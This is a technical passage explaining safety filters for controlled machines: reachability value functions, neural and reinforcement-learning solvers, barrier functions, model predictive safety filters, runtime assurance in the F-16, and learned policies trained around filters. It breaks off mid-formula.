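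Sometimes the problem splits into smaller ones. Suppose a machine moves along three axes, each with its own motor, disturbance and pair of walls. No axis affects another, and the overall margin is the smallest of the three margins, so V is exactly the smallest of three separate values. Three grids of 10,000 cells then replace one of 10¹² cells.

The split fails when one input has to satisfy several constraints at once, as with the motorboat between two barges. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) examines a chase in which a pursuer tries to make two other vehicles collide, either with the pursuer or with each other. Engineers usually solve such problems one pair at a time and treat a state as unsafe if it is unsafe for any pair. This is too optimistic, because a manoeuvre that escapes the pursuer may lead into the other fleeing vehicle. The full solution showed that the pursuer could force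 a crash from some starting positions that were safe for every pair considered separately.

### Neural solvers

Bansal and Tomlin obtained that solution in nine state variables without a grid. Their method, DeepReach, represents V(x, t) with a neural network and trains it on the variational inequality itself. The training loss measures how far the left side of the inequality is from zero at randomly chosen states and times. Another term penalises any difference between V and l at time T, which excludes the constant solutions. Training starts at T and gradually extends to earlier times, as a grid solver does.

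The network has to get the gradient of V right as well as V itself, because H depends on the gradient. Bansal and Tomlin therefore used sine activations. With the more common ReLU, tanh and sigmoid activations, the mean squared error was about ten times as high.

| Problem | State variables | Cells at 100 points each | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, relative coordinates | 3 | 10⁶ | 16 hours |
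| Two vehicles, separate coordinates | 6 | 10¹² | 17 hours |
| Three vehicles | 9 | 10¹⁸ | 20 hours |
| Two cars passing a stranded one | 10 | 10²⁰ | 25 hours |

The first two rows describe the same game, and doubling the number of variables added only an hour. Bansal and Tomlin infer that the effort depends on how complicated V is, not directly on the number of variables. They do not expect this to overcome the curse of dimensionality in general.

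The three-variable problem is small enough to check against a solution computed on a grid. DeepReach put 0.43 per cent of the volume on the wrong side of the boundary. That is accurate on average, but a safety filter has to act at the boundary. Bansal and Tomlin claim no guarantee for the learned solution, since the network will make some errors.

Derajić's dissertation offers a more recent alternative for control-affine systems, where H is linear in u and its maximum therefore lies at a corner of the set of allowed inputs. For the braking car, the corners are u = 1 and u = −1. A graphics processor searches over sequences of corner inputs to estimate V at scattered states, and a network learns from both these estimates and the variational inequality. This method produced candidate barrier functions for systems with up to 13 state variables. The larger systems have no reference solution, so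 Derajić assesses their candidates by using them in simulations of the machines.

### Learning V from trials

DeepReach needs a model of the dynamics. Reinforcement learning can estimate V from observed steps alone, but its usual equations are built for sums. For a minimum, without a disturbance, the corresponding equation in discrete time is

V(x) = min { l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) },

which *CrossSafe* (2026), a paper on safety filters shared between different robots, uses as its starting point. The smallest margin from now on is either the present one or the smallest one from the next state on.

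A learning algorithm starts with arbitrary values and applies such an equation repeatedly to correct them. Here that can fail. If every margin is at least −1 and the initial guess is V = −1 everywhere, each update returns min{l, −1} = −1, and the algorithm never learns anything. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this by discounting. To derive their equation, suppose that the run ends at each step with probability 1 − γ. If it ends, only the present margin l(x) counts. If it continues, the result is the smaller of l(x) and the value of the next state. Weighting the two cases gives the discounted safety Bellman equation

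V(x) = (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min { l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }.

For a car parked 10 metres from the wall, with γ = 0.99, an initial guess of −1 now becomes 0.1 − 0.99 = −0.89 after one update and approaches 10 as the updates continue. If two guesses differ by at most e, taking the maximum over u and the minimum with l cannot increase the difference, and multiplying by γ shrinks it to at most γe. The update is therefore a contraction, so it has exactly one solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting guess.

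To work without a model, the algorithm learns a value Q(x, u) for each state and input. After observing that input u led from x to x′, it moves Q(x, u) towards

(1 − γ) l(x) + γ min { l(x), max over u′ of Q(x′, u′) }.

Fisac and colleagues compared this method's results with analytic and numerical solutions, and learned safe sets and policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) applies a discounted operator of this kind to cars. According to the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), if there is a disturbance, the algorithm must also learn how this opponent would play, or learn a model of it.

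Discounting makes V too optimistic, because it mixes the present margin into the worst one. Suppose the braking car is at p = 1.9 with v = −2, and the controller takes ten steps a second. The car needs 2 metres to stop, so the true value is −0.1 and a crash is certain. With γ = 0.99, the discounted value is about +0.04, which marks the state as safe. At this speed, the discounted equation counts the car as safe at 1.86 metres or more. With γ = 0.999, the threshold rises to 1.99 metres, close to the correct 2, but reaching the same accuracy takes about ten times as many updates. *λ-Reachability* (2026) notes that the solution approaches the true value as γ approaches 1. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticises earlier discounted equations for changing what reachability means, and proposes an operator designed to preserve the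 set's true boundary.

The contraction proof assumes that every state is updated exactly. A neural network is trained on only a sample of states, and each correction also changes its output at other states. According to the 2024 survey, guarantees within a limited number of trials are hard to obtain because networks need many samples and are prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data destroys what they had learned. A small error in V can also matter a good deal. If the network overestimates V by 0.05 near the boundary, it classifies a car travelling at 2 metres per second as safe when the car is 5 centimetres too close to stop. Even if the network's values are accurate, their gradient may be wrong, causing a filter to choose the wrong input.

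Since V never exceeds l, Derajić writes the learned value as l(x) − r(x) and builds the network so that r is never negative. This ensures that no state that already violates the constraint can count as safe, whatever the network learns. For the braking car, r is the braking distance, and the car can still brake too late if the network underestimates it.

### From value function to barrier function

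Inside the safe set, V meets almost all the requirements for a barrier function. The variational inequality gives H ≥ 0 wherever the gradient exists, so some allowed input keeps V from falling. The barrier inequality therefore holds for every α, since it lets V fall at a rate of up to α(V). For the braking car, V is the same function that the fallback policy "brake fully" produced in the previous section. Unlike most hand-made candidates, V automatically accounts for the input limits.

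Derajić names two restrictions. First, the inequality may fail outside the safe set. At p = 1.9 and v = −2, V is −0.1 and the inequality requires it to rise, but even full braking only holds it constant. Second, V may have kinks. Suppose a boat with a fixed forward speed heads for the exact centre of a pillar. Passing on the left is as good as passing on the right, and V rises if the boat shifts to either side. A grid estimate that averages the slopes on the two sides is zero, so a filter using that estimate would treat steering as having no effect.

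Control barrier-value functions build the barrier's permitted rate of decrease into the game. In place of l(x(t)), the score uses the margin multiplied by a growing factor:

B(x) = inf over w, sup over u, of inf { exp(κt) l(x(t)) : t ≥ 0 }.

Here κ is the barrier's decay rate, written γ in the previous section. The factor is positive, so it doesn't change the sign of the margin, and B ≥ 0 describes the same safe set as V ≥ 0. Under best play, B falls no faster than exp(−κt), which is the barrier inequality with α(B) = κB. The inequality also holds outside the safe set wherever B is finite and differentiable.

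Filters based on B and V protect the same set, but the one based on B can leave the task policy more freedom at the same κ. For the braking car at p = 4 and v = −2, with κ = 1 and no disturbance, V is 2 and changes at the rate −2(1 − u), so a filter based on V forbids any acceleration towards the wall. B equals the full distance of 4 and falls at a rate of 2, below the permitted 4, so a filter based on B allows every input.

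However, the growing factor gives later margins more weight, while learning relies on a contraction in the discounted Bellman equation that requires giving them less. The 2024 survey finds no parameter value that serves both purposes and describes learning a barrier function this way during operation as an open challenge.

### When the set is the largest

The set V ≥ 0 is the largest safe set if V is the exact solution for an infinite horizon. It is the largest for the model used to compute V, including the input limits, disturbance bound and order of play. If the real disturbance never exceeds 0.1, the car can stop safely from some states outside the set computed with a bound of 0.2.

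Approximations often make the set too large, which is more dangerous than making it too small. Stopping the backward computation early has this effect, since V then covers only the next few seconds. Discounting, ignoring the delay between a computer's commands, and solving a crowded scene pair by pair also enlarge the set. The set is also specific to one constraint, so the old V no longer applies when a robot discovers a new obstacle. Derajić's networks therefore take the observed surroundings as an additional input.

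An engineer can guard against such errors by requiring V ≥ ε for a small positive ε, which shrinks the set. For the exact V, this smaller set is also control invariant, since the controller can always stop V from falling. If a learned value never exceeds the true one by more than ε, every state where the learned value is at least ε lies in the true safe set. For the braking car at 2 metres per second without a disturbance, ε = 0.1 shortens the safe stretch of road by 10 centimetres. Nobody knows the right ε for a neural network in advance, so engineers estimate it with statistical tests.

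## Model predictive control and predictive safety filters

Reachability analysis works out in advance what to do in every state, so the computation it needs grows steeply with the number of state variables. Model predictive control (MPC) plans only from the machine's current state. At every step, a computer plans a short way ahead, applies the first input of the plan, and plans again from the next measured state.

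### The planning problem

Let n be the number of planned steps, called the horizon. From the measured state x, the computer chooses inputs û₀, û₁, …, ûₙ₋₁ that

minimise Σ ℓ(x̂ᵢ, ûᵢ) over the steps i = 0, …, n − 1

subject to x̂₀ = x, x̂ᵢ₊₁ = f(x̂ᵢ, ûᵢ), x̂ᵢ ∈ X, ûᵢ ∈ U.

The hats mark planned quantities, which may differ from the actual ones. X is the constraint set, U is the set of allowed inputs, and ℓ is the task cost of one step. Engineers also call the method receding-horizon control, because the end of the plan moves forward at each step.

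A plan that satisfies the constraints up to its last step may still end in a state from which a violation is unavoidable. Take the braking car with |u| ≤ 1 and the wall at p = 0, and let the computer issue a command every half second. Then

pₖ₊₁ = pₖ + 0.5vₖ + 0.125uₖ, vₖ₊₁ = vₖ + 0.5uₖ.

Suppose the car is at p = 3 with v = −3 and the computer plans one step ahead. Every allowed input leaves the car at least 1.375 metres from the wall, so the problem has a solution. If the computer chooses full braking, the car reaches p = 1.625 with v = −2.5. Every input is again feasible, and full braking takes the car to p = 0.5 with v = −2. At the third step, even full braking would put the car at 0.5 − 1 + 0.125 = −0.375, past the wall, so the problem has no solution.

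The car could not have stopped in time even at the start, since it needs 4.5 metres to stop from that speed. The planner itself can bring the car into this state. At p = 4.5 and v = −3 the car can just stop in time, but coasting for half a second breaks no constraint, and a task cost that rewards speed favours coasting. The car then arrives at p = 3 with v = −3.

Planning three steps ahead doesn't help. From p = 4.5, the inputs 0, 1, 1 satisfy every constraint and end with the car half a metre from the wall, moving at 2 metres per second. The computer applies the first input, so the car coasts, and at the next step the computer finds no solution. For this car, a horizon that always covers the time needed to stop avoids the problem, but stopping from 20 metres per second with these brakes takes 40 steps.

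### Recursive feasibility

The usual remedy is to add one more constraint, x̂ₙ ∈ S_f. The terminal set S_f is a control-invariant set inside the constraint set, with a known terminal controller π_f that uses only allowed inputs and keeps the state in S_f. For the car, S_f can be the set of parked states (v = 0, p ≥ 0), with the controller u = 0. With a horizon of six steps, the only feasible plan from p = 4.5 and v = −3 is now to brake fully for three seconds.

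With this constraint, the planning problem is recursively feasible, meaning that if it has a solution now, it has one at every later step. To prove this, suppose the computer has found a plan with inputs û₀, …, ûₙ₋₁ and states x̂₀, …, x̂ₙ, and applies û₀. For the next step, drop û₀ from the plan and append the terminal controller's input at the other end:

û₁, û₂, …, ûₙ₋₁, π_f(x̂ₙ).

This shifted plan satisfies every constraint of the new problem:

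- It starts at the measured state, because an exact model puts the machine at x̂₁.
- Its inputs are allowed. All but the last come from the old plan, and π_f uses only allowed inputs in S_f.
- Its states satisfy the constraints. Those before x̂ₙ did so in the old plan, and x̂ₙ lies in S_f, which is inside X.
- It ends in S_f, because π_f keeps the state there.

The new problem therefore has at least one solution, and the same argument applies at every later step. The computer can choose a better plan than the shifted one.

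Only the first check relies on the exact model, but a small model error is enough to make that check fail. If the brakes deliver 0.9 instead of 1, the car that starts at p = 4.5 and v = −3 is at p ≈ 3.11 with v = −2.55 after half a second. Even with perfect brakes from then on, it would need 3.25 metres to stop.

The other three checks depend on the terminal set and on constraints that stay the same. If a pedestrian steps onto the road, the old plan may run through the spot where she now stands, in which case the shifted plan is no longer feasible.

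The proof shows that a solution exists, but not that a solver will find it before the next command is due. Safety here requires only a feasible plan, so the solver can stop before it reaches the optimum. If it finds no feasible plan in time, the computer can use the shifted plan, which takes almost no work to construct. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists such a fallback for failed optimisation as a requirement for a safety filter.

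### Tubes and tightened constraints

Tube MPC extends the proof to machines with disturbances. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, set it out for linear systems

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ + wₖ,

where w stays in a known bounded set. The computer plans as if w were zero, and the machine applies

u = û₀ + K(x − x̂₀).

The second term is feedback that pulls the machine back towards the plan. Subtracting the planned motion from the real one shows that the error e = x − x̂ follows

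eₖ₊₁ = (A + BK)eₖ + wₖ.

If K makes errors shrink without disturbances, there is a bounded set Ω that the error never leaves once inside, for any w within its bound. The real trajectory then stays in a tube around the plan, with Ω as its cross-section.

The plan has to leave room for the tube, so its states must lie in the Pontryagin difference

X ⊖ Ω = {z : z + e ∈ X for every e in Ω},

which contains the points that stay in X whatever error from Ω is added. The planned inputs must lie in U ⊖ KΩ, because the feedback needs part of the available input. The terminal set must also be control invariant for the disturbance-free model under these tightened limits.

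Suppose a robot moves sideways in a corridor, with x its distance in metres from the centre line:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + uₖ + wₖ, |x| ≤ 1, |u| ≤ 0.5, |w| ≤ 0.1.

With K = −0.5, the error follows eₖ₊₁ = 0.5eₖ + wₖ. An error of at most 0.2 becomes at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so Ω is the interval from −0.2 to 0.2. The plan must satisfy |x̂| ≤ 0.8 and |û| ≤ 0.4.

A robot with a task at the wall, x = 1, therefore stops at 0.8. Half of this margin is unavoidable, because no policy can safely aim beyond 0.9 when a disturbance of 0.1 may follow. The other half comes from the gentle feedback, K = −0.5. With K = −1 the robot corrects each error in one step and the margin falls to 0.1, but a machine with momentum usually cannot correct its position so quickly. If the engineer doubles the assumed disturbance as a precaution, the tube with K = −0.5 also doubles, and the plan has to stay within 0.6 of the centre.

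Recursive feasibility holds because the plan can start at any x̂₀ with x − x̂₀ in Ω, not only at the measured state x. After one step, the machine's state is in the tube around x̂₁, so the shifted plan can start at x̂₁.

This freedom also reduces the conservatism. At x = 0.6, a plan that starts at the robot's own position can use an input of at most 0.2. If the plan starts at 0.4 instead, û₀ can be 0.4, and the feedback subtracts 0.1, so the robot's input is 0.3. The robot ends up between 0.8 and 1, still inside the corridor.

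The tube can reduce the range available to the inputs much more than the range available to the states. Wabersich and Zeilinger simulated a mass on a spring with a model whose parameters were 20 per cent off, and estimated the tube from 600 measurements. The tube takes up only 0.15 of the position limit of 1, but the feedback may need 1.4 of the available input of 2.5, leaving less than half for the plan.

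A tube of constant width imposes the full margin from the first planned step, although errors take time to build up. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, tighten the constraints gradually instead. In planned step i, each limit shrinks by the fraction

εᵢ = ε(1 + r + r² + … + rⁱ⁻¹), with ε₀ = 0,

where ε reflects the size of the model error and r, a number below 1, reflects how fast feedback can shrink an existing error. They used ε = 0.02 and r ≈ 0.995 for a pendulum whose angle had to stay below 185 degrees. The limit is then about 181 degrees one step ahead and 149 degrees ten steps ahead.

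They prove that for every ε, the guarantee holds with the chosen probability if the model error is small enough. The theorem doesn't give matching values of ε and model error for the pendulum, so they chose the tightening by random simulation. The section on learned models covers how to obtain error bounds and tubes from data.

### The predictive safety filter

The proof of recursive feasibility never uses the task cost. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore replace it with the distance to the input u_des that a learned policy proposes:

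minimise |û₀ − u_des|

subject to the same constraints as before, including x̂ₙ ∈ S_f.

A predictive safety filter finds the safe plan whose first input is closest to the proposed input, and applies that first input. If some safe plan begins with the proposed input itself, the minimum distance is zero and the filter leaves the input unchanged. The rest of the plan is a backup that the machine may never carry out, because the computer makes a new plan at the next step.

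In the braking car example, suppose the filter has a horizon of ten steps and uses the parked states as its terminal set, and a learned policy proposes coasting at v = −3. At p = 6, coasting takes the car to p = 4.5, from which it can still stop, so the filter does nothing. At p = 5.5, coasting would leave the car 4 metres from the wall, half a metre too close to stop in time. The filter therefore brakes at about 0.3, which leaves the car barely able to stop by braking fully from the next step on.

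The filter's terminal set need not be invariant, as long as the terminal controller satisfies the constraints forever from every state in it. Without invariance, the planning problem may have no solution at some step. The computer then follows the rest of the last plan, with a horizon that shrinks by one at each step, and switches to the terminal controller when the plan ends. For the pendulum, Wabersich and Zeilinger chose a terminal set of angles within 30 degrees of the bottom and speeds up to 30 degrees per second, and a terminal controller that keeps the motor off. A pendulum at 30 degrees that is still rising leaves this set, but it soon swings back without violating the constraints.

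In that simulation, a learning algorithm had to swing the pendulum up to 180 degrees without exceeding 185. With a horizon of 20 steps, it succeeded after 8 episodes (about 30 seconds of motion) without violating any constraint. The filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the same algorithm violated constraints. In the spring example, applying the input signal unfiltered violated a constraint within the first few steps. The filter changed the signal only near the edge of the safe set.

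Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, tested the filter on a physical miniature race car. It kept the car on the track both when a person was driving and when a neural network was learning to imitate a driver. Their model of the car has six state variables and includes the nonlinear forces of sliding tyres, which matter in aggressive driving. To their knowledge, this was the first experimental use of a predictive filter on such a complex, fast system. *Chronos and CRS* (2022), a hardware and software platform for miniature cars, includes a filter of the same design.

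Both versions penalize rapid changes in the input, because otherwise the command can fluctuate quickly between the policy's input and the filter's at the edge of the constraints. This penalty makes the filter slightly change even safe inputs. For example, if the last input was 0, the policy proposes a safe input of 1, and the weight on the distance from the proposed input is 100 times the weight on the change from the last input, the filter outputs 0.99.

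An input close to the proposed one can be safe but fail to accomplish the task. A learned policy may have several options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, and its preferred option may be blocked. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) reports simulations of 50 scenarios in which the preferred option was infeasible. With a ten-step horizon, a filter that considered only this option had no collisions but never succeeded at the task. Running separate filters for four options in parallel did no better. The paper's own filter, which also considers four options, succeeded in 48 of the 50 scenarios, again without a collision.

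### A safe set without a formula

The states from which the filter's problem has a solution form a safe set. They all satisfy the constraints, and recursive feasibility means that the filtered machine never leaves the set. The designer doesn't have to compute this set in advance, because the computer can check whether a state belongs to it by trying to solve the problem from that state.

The feasible set grows or stays the same as the horizon lengthens, because the terminal controller can extend any plan of n steps to n + 1. If the car's plan must end with it parked, n steps of half a second can reduce its speed by at most n/2 metres per second. A horizon of 6 steps therefore limits the car to 3 metres per second, even a kilometre from the wall, while a horizon of 20 allows 10.

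A larger terminal set has a similar effect. If S_f were the largest safe set, one step would be enough, and the filter would reduce to the one-step test for control invariance. Tearle and colleagues enlarged the terminal set because memory and processing power limit the horizon. *Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control* (Didier, Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) names short horizons and model uncertainty as the main sources of conservative interventions.

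Even an unlimited horizon may not produce the largest safe set, because every plan must end in the terminal set S_f. Suppose a boat can circle safely in either of two lagoons with no passage between them. If S_f lies in one lagoon, the filter has no solution for a boat in the other, even though the boat is safe there.

### Computation at every step

The three main filters divide the work differently between the design stage and operation, as Schoellig and colleagues point out:

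| Filter | Before operation | At every step |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | compute V over the whole state space | look up V and its gradient |
| Barrier function | find a valid h | solve a one-step problem |
| Predictive | find a terminal set, which may be small | optimise a plan of n steps |

For linear dynamics and linear inequality constraints, the predictive problem is a quadratic programme, but a much larger one than the barrier filter's. For a car with two inputs and a horizon of 50 steps, the predictive problem has 100 input variables, while the barrier filter's has two. With nonlinear dynamics, the predictive problem is generally non-convex, while the barrier condition in continuous time remains linear in the input for every control-affine system.

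The barrier filter also has a more predictable running time. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) presents a method in which the number of operations grows as m log m for m inputs and doesn't depend on how quickly a solver converges. Establishing a worst-case time on real hardware would still require an analysis of the compiled program. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), the barrier step of a robot's filter took a median of 2.0 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and 99 per cent of steps took at most 2.2 milliseconds. One call of the learned policy took 177 milliseconds on the same platform's graphics chip. That system is too different from the race car for a direct comparison with predictive filters.

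In return, the predictive filter does not need a grid. Didier and colleagues give numerical examples with up to 16 state variables, far more than a grid can handle, though only for linear systems.

Model predictive shielding reduces online computation by simulating one fixed fallback policy instead of searching for a plan. If the fallback would keep the machine safe after the proposed input, the shield allows it. Otherwise, the fallback takes over. As with a barrier built from a fallback policy, a poor fallback makes the safe set small. A car that could swerve around an obstacle but has only braking as its fallback must slow down much earlier.

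*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a comparative review, finds this dependence on the fallback policy and the model in all three methods it covers. One of them, gatekeeper, searches over possible times for the fallback to take over, which lets the task policy keep control longer. If the horizon is too short or the search too coarse, gatekeeper behaves almost like plain shielding.

### Non-convex problems, slack variables and terminal sets

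A solver for a non-convex problem may return a plan that is only locally optimal, or no plan at all. A locally optimal plan is still safe, because the safety proof requires only feasibility, but it can make the filter interfere more than necessary. For example, if the last plan passed an obstacle on the left and the policy now steers right, a solver that starts from the last plan may keep to the left, even though both sides are safe. If the solver finds no plan, the filter can still use the shifted previous plan, provided that the disturbance stayed within its bound.

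If the disturbance exceeds the bound, the machine may land in a state from which no plan satisfies the constraints. Engineers therefore often soften the constraints, with a slack variable for each permitted violation. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) describes a two-stage filter that first finds the smallest total slack and then, with that slack fixed, finds the input closest to the proposed one. Inside the safe set, where the original problem has a solution, the smallest slack is zero and the filter's output is the same as before.

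Outside it, plain slack variables are not guaranteed to bring the machine back. The shifted plan contains the same future violations one step sooner, so the shifting argument shows only that the total slack need not rise. Each new plan could still postpone the violation again.

To reduce the slack, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the constraints by an amount Δᵢ that increases with each planned step. When a planned state moves from step i + 1 to step i, its limit loosens, so any slack it needed shrinks by Δᵢ₊₁ − Δᵢ or disappears. They also replace the terminal set with a barrier function whose value some allowed input can always improve when the state is outside that set. If the weight on the terminal slack is large enough, the smallest total slack is a discrete-time barrier function, and the machine converges back to the safe set from a known region around it.

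In simulation, a car travelling at about 5 metres per second had to stay within 2 metres of the centre line, with a horizon of 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds. All simulated trajectories from the extreme points of the recovery region returned to the safe set. The result assumes no further disturbance, and the car breaks the constraint until it returns, which is acceptable only for minor rules.

Terminal sets are harder to justify, because an error in one undermines the proof without making the planning problem infeasible. Tearle and colleagues call constructing this set the main difficulty in designing their filter. Many machines allow a simple choice, such as a neighbourhood of a stable resting state or, as *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2019) suggests, a conservative set with a known safe controller. A race car at speed has no resting state nearby,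 so Tearle and colleagues based the set on driving along the centre line at constant speed. They designed a controller from linearised models for a range of track curvatures, then checked that the set was invariant for the nonlinear model.

Such a check is itself an optimisation problem, which searches the set for a state from which the controller would drive the machine out of the set. If the problem is non-convex, a solver can miss such a state, and the filter would then plan towards a set that the machine may leave. Wabersich and Zeilinger recommend repeating the search from many random starting points, which finds the worst state with high probability but does not prove that the state found is the worst.

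The designer can start with a small terminal set and enlarge it during operation. When the dynamics are linear and the constraints convex, averaging safe plans from two states gives a safe plan from their midpoint. Every state between past feasible states is therefore safe, and the computer can add the whole region to the terminal set. In the spring example with a horizon of 10, Wabersich and Zeilinger started from a single planned end point, the resting position, surrounded by its tube. After 115 steps, the terminal set covered a significant part of the state space. The averaging argument fails for the race car because the average of two steering plans does not generally produce the average of the two paths.

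## Safety filters around learned policies

Reachability, barrier and predictive filters all take the state x and a proposed input u and return the input φ(x, u) that the machine applies, but they compute it differently. The proposal may come from a neural network, a person or a random number generator. A safety filter is valid if the constraints hold forever whatever the source proposes, provided the machine starts in a suitable state and the disturbance stays within its bound.

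### Fallback, monitor and intervention

Hsu and colleagues describe every such filter as a combination of a fallback policy β, a safety monitor Δ and an intervention rule φ. Let S_β be the set of states from which β satisfies the constraints forever, for every disturbance w in the uncertainty set. The monitor is a function that gives a number for each state and input, and it must satisfy

Δ(x, u) ≥ 0 implies that x breaks no constraint and f(x, u, w) ∈ S_β for every w.

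The monitor therefore accepts an input only if the fallback could still keep the machine safe one step later. The converse does not hold, so the monitor may also reject harmless inputs, which reduces performance but not safety.

The intervention rule must preserve a passing result:

Δ(x, β(x)) ≥ 0 implies Δ(x, φ(x, u)) ≥ 0 for every proposed u.

The filter's output must pass the monitor whenever the fallback's input would. Hsu and colleagues prove that if the fallback's input passes in the starting state, the filtered machine satisfies the constraints forever under any task policy. The fallback must always be available, even if the machine never uses it.

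In the starting state, the filter's output passes the monitor, so the next state x₁ lies in S_β. To repeat this step of the proof from x₁, the fallback's input must pass the monitor there too, and the two conditions above do not ensure this. Suppose a monitor for the braking car rejects every input once the car moves faster than 1 metre per second. At 0.95 metres per second, far from the wall, the monitor lets the car accelerate for half a second. The car then travels at 1.45 metres per second, where even full braking fails the monitor, so the second condition no longer restricts the filter. A filter that then let every proposal through would satisfy both conditions and still allow a crash.

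There are two ways to close this gap. The designer can require that after any passing input, the fallback's input passes in the next state. Alternatively, the filter can apply β whenever a proposal fails. Since β keeps the machine in S_β, and passing inputs also lead to S_β, the machine then never leaves that set. The standard filters, when valid, satisfy the first requirement:

| Filter | Fallback policy | Test for a proposed input | Usual intervention |
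|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | the policy that maximises V | V ≥ 0 in the next state, for the worst disturbance | switch to the fallback |
| Barrier | the input that raises h fastest | h falls no faster than α(h) | nearest passing input |
| Predictive | the rest of the last plan, then the terminal controller | some safe plan starts with this input | nearest passing input |
| Shielding | a fixed policy, such as full braking | the fallback would then reach a terminal set without a violation | switch to the fallback |

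The barrier filter's fallback is only implicit, because the optimisation directly finds an input that passes the filter's check. If a computer holds each input for T seconds, Hsu and colleagues also require α(h) < h/T, so that h cannot fall to zero within one step. With α(h) = γh and ten commands a second, γ must be below 10. In their proof, they treat the rate of change of h as constant during each step and ignore the resulting error.

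For shielding, suppose the fallback reaches the terminal set within n steps of the proposed input. One step later it needs at most n − 1 steps, and it can remain in the terminal set afterwards, so the fallback's input passes the test again. With disturbances, the filter has to simulate every possible outcome (the forward-reachable set) instead of a single trajectory. For the braking car with |u| ≤ 1 and a push of up to 0.2 in either direction, full braking from p = 2 and v = −1.6 ends between 0.4 and 0.93 metres from the wall, so the state is safe. From the same position with v = −2, some outcomes lie beyond the wall, so an input that leads to this state fails the test.

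The word "shield" also has a narrower meaning in reinforcement learning. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a filter that engineers compute on a simplified model with finitely many states. The guarantee then also depends on how well that model represents the machine.

Hsu and colleagues extend the theorem to incomplete knowledge by replacing the state with an information state, which contains everything the machine has observed. Suppose a robot explores an unmapped building where nothing else moves. Its filter lets an input through only if the robot could then stop within the area its sensors have already confirmed as free. New observations can only enlarge this area, so a stopping manoeuvre that is safe now stays safe. If a person can walk into the confirmed area, the manoeuvre may not stay safe, and the proof fails.

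### Switching and least-change correction

A switching filter can make a machine shake, an effect engineers call chatter. Suppose the braking car is stopped at the wall and receives ten commands a second, and its task policy always proposes u = −1, full acceleration towards the wall. A reachability filter rejects the proposal and applies u = 1, which maximises V, and the car backs away. The next two proposals pass because the car could still stop after each of them. The filter must then brake fully, and the car comes to rest at the wall again. The input repeats the sequence 1, −1, −1, 1 every 0.4 seconds.

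A filter that picks the input closest to the task policy's among those that pass its check returns u = 0 in the same state, so the car stands still. Barrier filters also begin to slow the machine before it reaches the boundary, so the input changes gradually from the task policy's to the filter's.

Least-change filters, however, must be able to search the inputs that pass the test, and they need a meaningful measure of the distance between inputs. A steering angle of 9 degrees is close to one of 10, but there is no such obvious distance between two sentences or two purchases. A switching filter needs only a test and one fallback input, so it is common where a neural network has learned both.

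### Runtime assurance in a fighter aircraft

Aerospace engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance and call the task policy the "primary controller". *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) introduces the subject with the example of a filter around a human pilot.

The US F-16 fighter has carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System since autumn 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, flying at more than 400 knots. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A warning system sounded a pull-up alert, and his instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover. Around the third call, the collision avoidance system detected an imminent crash, rolled the wings level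 and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground, little more than three seconds from impact at its average rate of descent.

The system has the three parts that Hsu and colleagues describe. The fallback is a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up, the monitor predicts a collision with the ground, and the intervention is a switch to the fallback. The system did not need information about why the pilot had stopped responding. However, one successful recovery tests only a single case. A proof would have to show that the pull-up clears the terrain from every state in which the filter still leaves control to the pilot, given the errors in the terrain data, the measured position and the aircraft model.

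Runtime assurance is attractive mainly because it lets engineers use a primary controller they cannot verify. Commercial aviation defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one with a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. To show such a rate by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, a neural network would have to fly about 3 billion hours, or more than 340,000 years, without a failure. With a filter, engineers instead verify the monitor, the fallback and the intervention rule, which are usually much simpler than the network. They can then retrain the network without repeating this work.

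Hobbs and colleagues warn that designers who use runtime assurance still need some confidence in the primary controller, and that the method does not suit every system. The proof covers only the constraints that the designer has written down, so a filter that prevents an aircraft from hitting the ground would not stop it from flying to the wrong airport.

### Policies that press against the filter

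Separating the task from safety can also hurt performance. Suppose a robot can reach its goal through a short, narrow passage or a longer, wider one, and the filter never lets it enter the narrow passage. A policy that learned the task without the filter heads for the short route and waits at the entrance indefinitely, so the robot stays safe but never reaches its goal. A policy trained with the filter would have learned that the short route never leads to the goal.

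Some designers therefore design the task policy to account for the filter. In work that Hsu and colleagues review, adding the reachability value V to the reward made interventions less frequent and helped learning. Some planners also predict when the filter will intervene and choose a path that avoids the intervention. In one driving experiment, a car whose planner accounted for the filter swerved gently away from a vehicle edging into its path.

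Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, tested whether a policy can learn enough from a filter during training to work without it afterwards. In their simulation, a point robot controlled by velocity had to reach a goal among obstacles, with the positions of the start, the goal and the obstacles changing at random. The barrier h was the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall. During training, a barrier filter corrected each proposed velocity v to a safe velocity v_safe, and the policy received an additional reward

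min(∇h·v + αh, 0) + exp(−|v − v_safe|²/σ²) − 1.

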